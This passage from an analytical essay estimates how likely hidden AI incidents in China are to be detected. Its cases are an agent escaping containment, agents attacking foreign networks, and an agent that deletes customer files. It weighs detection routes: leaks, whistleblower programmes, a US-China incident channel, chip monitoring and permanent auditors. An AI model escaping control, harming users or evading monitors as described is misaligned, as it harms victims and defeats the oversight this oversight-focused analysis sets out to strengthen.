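| Saved posts | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Hours to days |
| Leaked documents | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Days to years |
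| Personal contacts | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Days to weeks |
| Deaths, hospital use, purchases | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | One to three months |
| Papers and released models | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Weeks for tests, months for papers |
| Logs held abroad | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Days to weeks |

For the contained escape, every public method has a poor chance, and together they do only slightly better. Allow 8% for a passage that reporters find in a published paper, 2% for a leak from a team of 20, and 3% for an engineer who tells a friend abroad. The chance that at least one of the three works is then

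1 − (0.92 × 0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 13%

Most of that comes from papers, so it depends on the developer choosing to publish, as the team that trained ROME did.

The domestic spread is easier to detect mainly because more people would know about it. If 500 people at the developer, the cloud provider and the four victims knew what happened, and each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking it within a year, there would be a 39% chance of at least one leak. Some of the victims' employees might also complain online before a manager told them not to. But many of them would know only that files had disappeared, and might blame a faulty update.

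A foreign attack is the only one of the four incidents that outside observers are likely to notice from logs held abroad. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents within days. The rating covers only noticing the activity, not understanding what caused it. The moderator of the German wiki saw the agents' posts but took them for spam. Tracing an attack through rented machines to a Chinese developer might succeed about one time in ten.

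Ordinary users are more likely than expert testers to find the product fault. Suppose the agent deletes files in one task out of 100,000. A testing group would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If customers gave the agent ten million tasks a day, it would delete files in about 100 of them, and some of the affected customers would post about it. Foreign customers could post on sites where Chinese censors can't remove the complaints. Someone would still have to realise that the complaints had a common cause, and the complaints would not show that the developer knew about the fault.

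The row for government intelligence is the hardest to fill in because no agency has said how much it can see inside Chinese AI companies. If an agency did find something, the public might not hear about it for years, as happened with the alleged nuclear test.

### One sign, two signs and silence

An observer who notices a sign has to decide how seriously to take it. The numbers below are illustrative. An analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a developer had a serious undisclosed incident last month. She then learns that the company has withdrawn an agent from sale overnight without explanation. She estimates that a company would do this 30% of the time after an incident and 3% of the time in an ordinary month, for example because of a licensing dispute. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.03, or 10.

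prior odds = 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0204

posterior odds = 0.0204 × 10 ≈ 0.204

probability = 0.204 ÷ (1 + 0.204) ≈ 17%

A company is ten times as likely to withdraw a product if it has had an incident, but a withdrawal still leaves a five in six chance that nothing happened, because few companies have incidents. Out of 1,000 such companies, 20 had an incident, and 6 of those withdrew a product. Of the other 980, 3%, or about 29, also withdrew one. So only 6 of the 35 withdrawals followed an incident.

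If a cloud company in Singapore then independently reports strange traffic from the developer's servers, and this second sign is equally strong, the odds rise tenfold again, to about 2.04, and the probability rises to 67%. If the second sign is instead a news article about the withdrawn product, the probability stays at 17%, because the article would have appeared whether or not there had been an incident. Many second signs are only partly independent of the first. A former employee who comments after reading the article may know something new or may only be guessing from it.

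The same formula applies when a method finds nothing. Suppose a method catches one contained escape in ten and never raises a false alarm. It would find nothing 90% of the time if there had been an escape and 100% of the time if there had not, so the ratio is 0.9. The odds fall from 0.0204 to 0.0184, and the probability falls from 2% to about 1.8%.

The analyst learns almost as little from silence about attacks on foreign targets, even though victims often notice them. If investigators have only a 9% chance of tracing an attack to the Chinese developer behind it, the absence of any accusation has a likelihood ratio of 0.91 and also leaves her estimate at about 1.8%. She would learn more from a list of unexplained attacks by AI agents, if victims were willing to share one.

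### The submarine disaster of August 2023

A well-known report about the Chinese navy shows how easily copies of one claim can be mistaken for independent evidence. On 21 August 2023, Lude Media, a YouTube channel run from the United States by an activist opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, posted on X that a Type 093 nuclear submarine had had an accident in the Taiwan Strait. H I Sutton's *Possible Fatal Accident Aboard Chinese Navy Nuclear Submarine* preserves an early version of the story, written as if it were a briefing for President Xi Jinping. This version said that submarine 417 caught on an anchor chain at 8:12 a.m. and took six hours to surface, by which time the oxygen had run out. It listed the dead as 22 officers, 7 students, 9 non-commissioned officers and 17 soldiers.

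Sutton, a naval analyst, tweeted about the rumour the next day, hoping to draw out more information. His tweet contained clear caveats, but Taiwanese and other media presented it as proof. On 28 August a blog called China Front named the captain as Xue Yongpeng and said its editor had verified that the story was "very likely to be true".

The story reached a much larger audience on 3 October, when the Daily Mail attributed it to a secret British report. The Times followed a day later. According to the passage quoted in La Nación's *Reportan que habrían muerto 55 marineros chinos en un submarino nuclear*, the accident happened at 8:12 local time and killed 22 officers, 7 officer cadets, 9 petty officers and 17 sailors, including Captain Xue Yong-Peng. All these details had been online for at least five weeks. The most striking new claim was that the chain belonged to a trap for American and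 British submarines.

The British document may have summarised the rumour, or Lude Media may have had a genuine Chinese briefing that British intelligence also obtained. The second possibility would help to authenticate the briefing, but the newspapers did not show that this happened, and Britain's defence ministry declined to comment. In either case, the rumour and the British report would have the same origin.

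A reader who initially thought the disaster 2% likely, and treated the rumour, the blog, the Mail and the Times as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 each, would end up more than 99% sure that it had happened. If all four came from one source, the ratio should be applied only once, which gives 17%. Even a ratio of 10 seems high for Lude Media, which critics have accused of spreading unsubstantiated claims.

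The other evidence was mostly unfavourable to the story or vague. Taiwan's defence ministry had detected no sign of a crash in or near the strait, though later versions placed the accident in the Yellow Sea. Sutton reports that radar satellite images from 24 August showed no submarine at Lianyungang, the port where it took shelter in one version. Thomas Shugart, who later spotted the cranes at Wuhan, told Radio Free Asia's *Did the Chinese submarine accident happen?* that six hours was too short to run out of oxygen unless something such as a fire had consumed it. He added that Chinese submarines had had air problems before, so the story might be partly true even if the details were wrong. A Taiwanese outlet reported instead that a torpedo had exploded in its tube. China called the reports "completely false", but it would presumably have said so even if they were true.

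Taiwan News reported that in 2024 Taiwan's intelligence chief, Tsai Ming-yen, acknowledged that a Chinese submarine had had some problems the previous year. That is better evidence because his agency has its own sources, but "some problems" could mean far less than 55 deaths. Others repeated his claim in stronger terms. EurAsian Times' *Did China Lose 2 Submarines In 1 Year?* says he acknowledged an accident involving a Type 093. An accident of some kind is quite possible, and China has hidden one before. All 70 people aboard a diesel submarine died in April 2003, and state media did not report the deaths until the following month. But nobody has confirmed the disaster that the newspapers described.

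Chris Carlson, a retired US naval intelligence analyst, suggested checking specific claims, such as whether Xue commanded submarine 417 and whether he was dead. This is a better approach than counting reports. A leaked account of an AI incident would contain details that could be checked too, including engineers' names, server addresses and times.

### Helping employees to report

Analysis can't make up for missing evidence, so some researchers have looked for ways to produce more of it. Most of their proposals are for checking whether countries obey a future treaty that limits AI development. An accident would not break such a treaty unless the treaty also required companies or governments to report accidents, but many of the same tools could help reveal one.

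AI has few features that inspectors can measure. Inspectors enforcing a Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell missile types apart by their neutron radiation, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Whistleblowing is the first of the 28 verification mechanisms he lists.

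An engineer whose employer or government is watching her cannot safely report through an encrypted app, because her phone may be compromised. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose regular visits to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. The company would have to send many employees, each for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also show an employee what her company had declared about her own work and ask whether it was true. She might recognise a false statement even if she didn't know the company was hiding something.

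Scher suggests adding money and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If this raised each person's chance of reporting an incident from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 people reported it would rise from 2% to 18%.

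Governments may see these incentives as an attempt to recruit spies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that relies partly on whistleblowers, concedes that rewards could look like paying citizens to defect. Rewards could also encourage false accusations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for claims that inspectors can confirm independently, but confirming a contained escape would probably require the company's own logs.

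A determined company could also limit the secret to a few loyal people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, but far fewer people would need to know about one incident, and that number will probably shrink as AI does more of the work. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though a company could remove that behaviour.

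*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as highly feasible within a year. The practical arrangements may be, but Beijing would still have to let DeepSeek engineers talk privately to foreign inspectors, and it currently restricts their travel partly to protect technical secrets.

### An incident channel between governments

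Governments have made more progress on the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. The channel grew out of an alert system that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days before the summit, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The two governments have not publicly explained in any detail what the channel is for. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The American proposal before the summit covered incidents that threaten national security, which might include an attack on a foreign hospital but would probably exclude an agent that never left its developer's cluster. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert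 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information by 17 November on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Hotlines between the United States and China have a mixed record. Calls went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The military line also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow when an AI agent is spreading between networks. But US officials reportedly used the military line in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an American attack, according to Lawfare.

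What counts as a hidden AI incident depends on the definition used. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes one that covers only an event "that becomes public", which excludes undisclosed incidents. Using another field's rules leaves a different gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that even a serious AI incident may trigger no duty to report if it involves no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction. China's current thresholds have much the same problem.

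An agreement would therefore need to cover near misses explicitly to include an escape that was contained. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists coverage of near misses among its criteria for judging incident reporting systems. Companies also need a reason to report events that nobody else would find. India's guidelines propose a national database where reporting carries no threat of penalty.

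Nuclear power offers a precedent for notifying other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster. It covers accidents that could send dangerous radiation across a border. A treaty on the same model would cover the foreign attack and perhaps a fault in an exported product, but not the contained escape, the incident outsiders are least likely to detect on their own.

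### Monitoring chips and inspecting companies

Monitoring the chips directly would not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Baker and colleagues describe three methods. Security features built into a chip could record its work. A *network tap*, a device on the cables between chips, could copy the data they exchange, and inspectors could check whether the data matched the work the company had declared. Sensors could measure the chips' power use, and inspectors could compare it with the amount the declared work should need.

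These tools are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Suppose that power measurements can account for a cluster's work to within 5%. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the work of 500 could go unnoticed, so the sensors would not detect an escaped agent running on eight chips, or 0.08% of the total. Chip records would be more useful after the event, because inspectors who already suspected an escape could check what a particular machine had been doing, provided the company could not alter or delete the records.

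Most of this equipment does not exist yet in a form that rival countries could trust. A government might suspect that the other side had built a secret weakness into the chips or the monitoring devices. Technicians could add some types of taps and sensors to existing data centres, but the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Precise power measurements could require millions of sensors, one per chip. Using one per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

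Developers would also worry about theft, since the parameters of a leading model are among their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues' main answer is *Confidential Computing*, in which the hardware lets an agreed program examine encrypted data and report only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Chipmakers already sell versions of this, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break them. The programs would also need a precise rule to check, such as a limit on computing power, and it would be hard to write one for whether an agent did anything alarming.

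Chip monitoring cannot cover hardware that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as AI needs fewer chips, finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail. This matters more for a secret military project than for accidents at Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose main data centres would be hard to leave out of a declaration.

Inspectors could look at much more than chips. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would be embarrassed, and one that acted on information from a secret source might expose the source. For AI, inspectors would also need to arrive before anyone deleted the logs.

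Keeping inspectors on site permanently would avoid that problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes full-time auditors inside leading AI developers. Their job would be to look for banned research, but an auditor who could also read security alerts would have a good chance of noticing a contained escape within days, a much better chance than any of the other proposals offers. An AI system could limit what the auditors saw by reading the company's code and documents and passing on only possible violations, although someone would have to make sure that the company had not learned to fool it.

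The auditors would be foreigners, or answer to foreigners, inside companies that both governments treat as strategic assets. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said after the September summit that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Beijing would also have reasons to refuse, starting with the possibility that an American auditor worked for the CIA. An auditor with the right access at Alibaba could have read the firewall alerts about ROME the day they came in, months before the paper appeared. In return, the United States would presumably have to let a Chinese auditor read the alerts at OpenAI.
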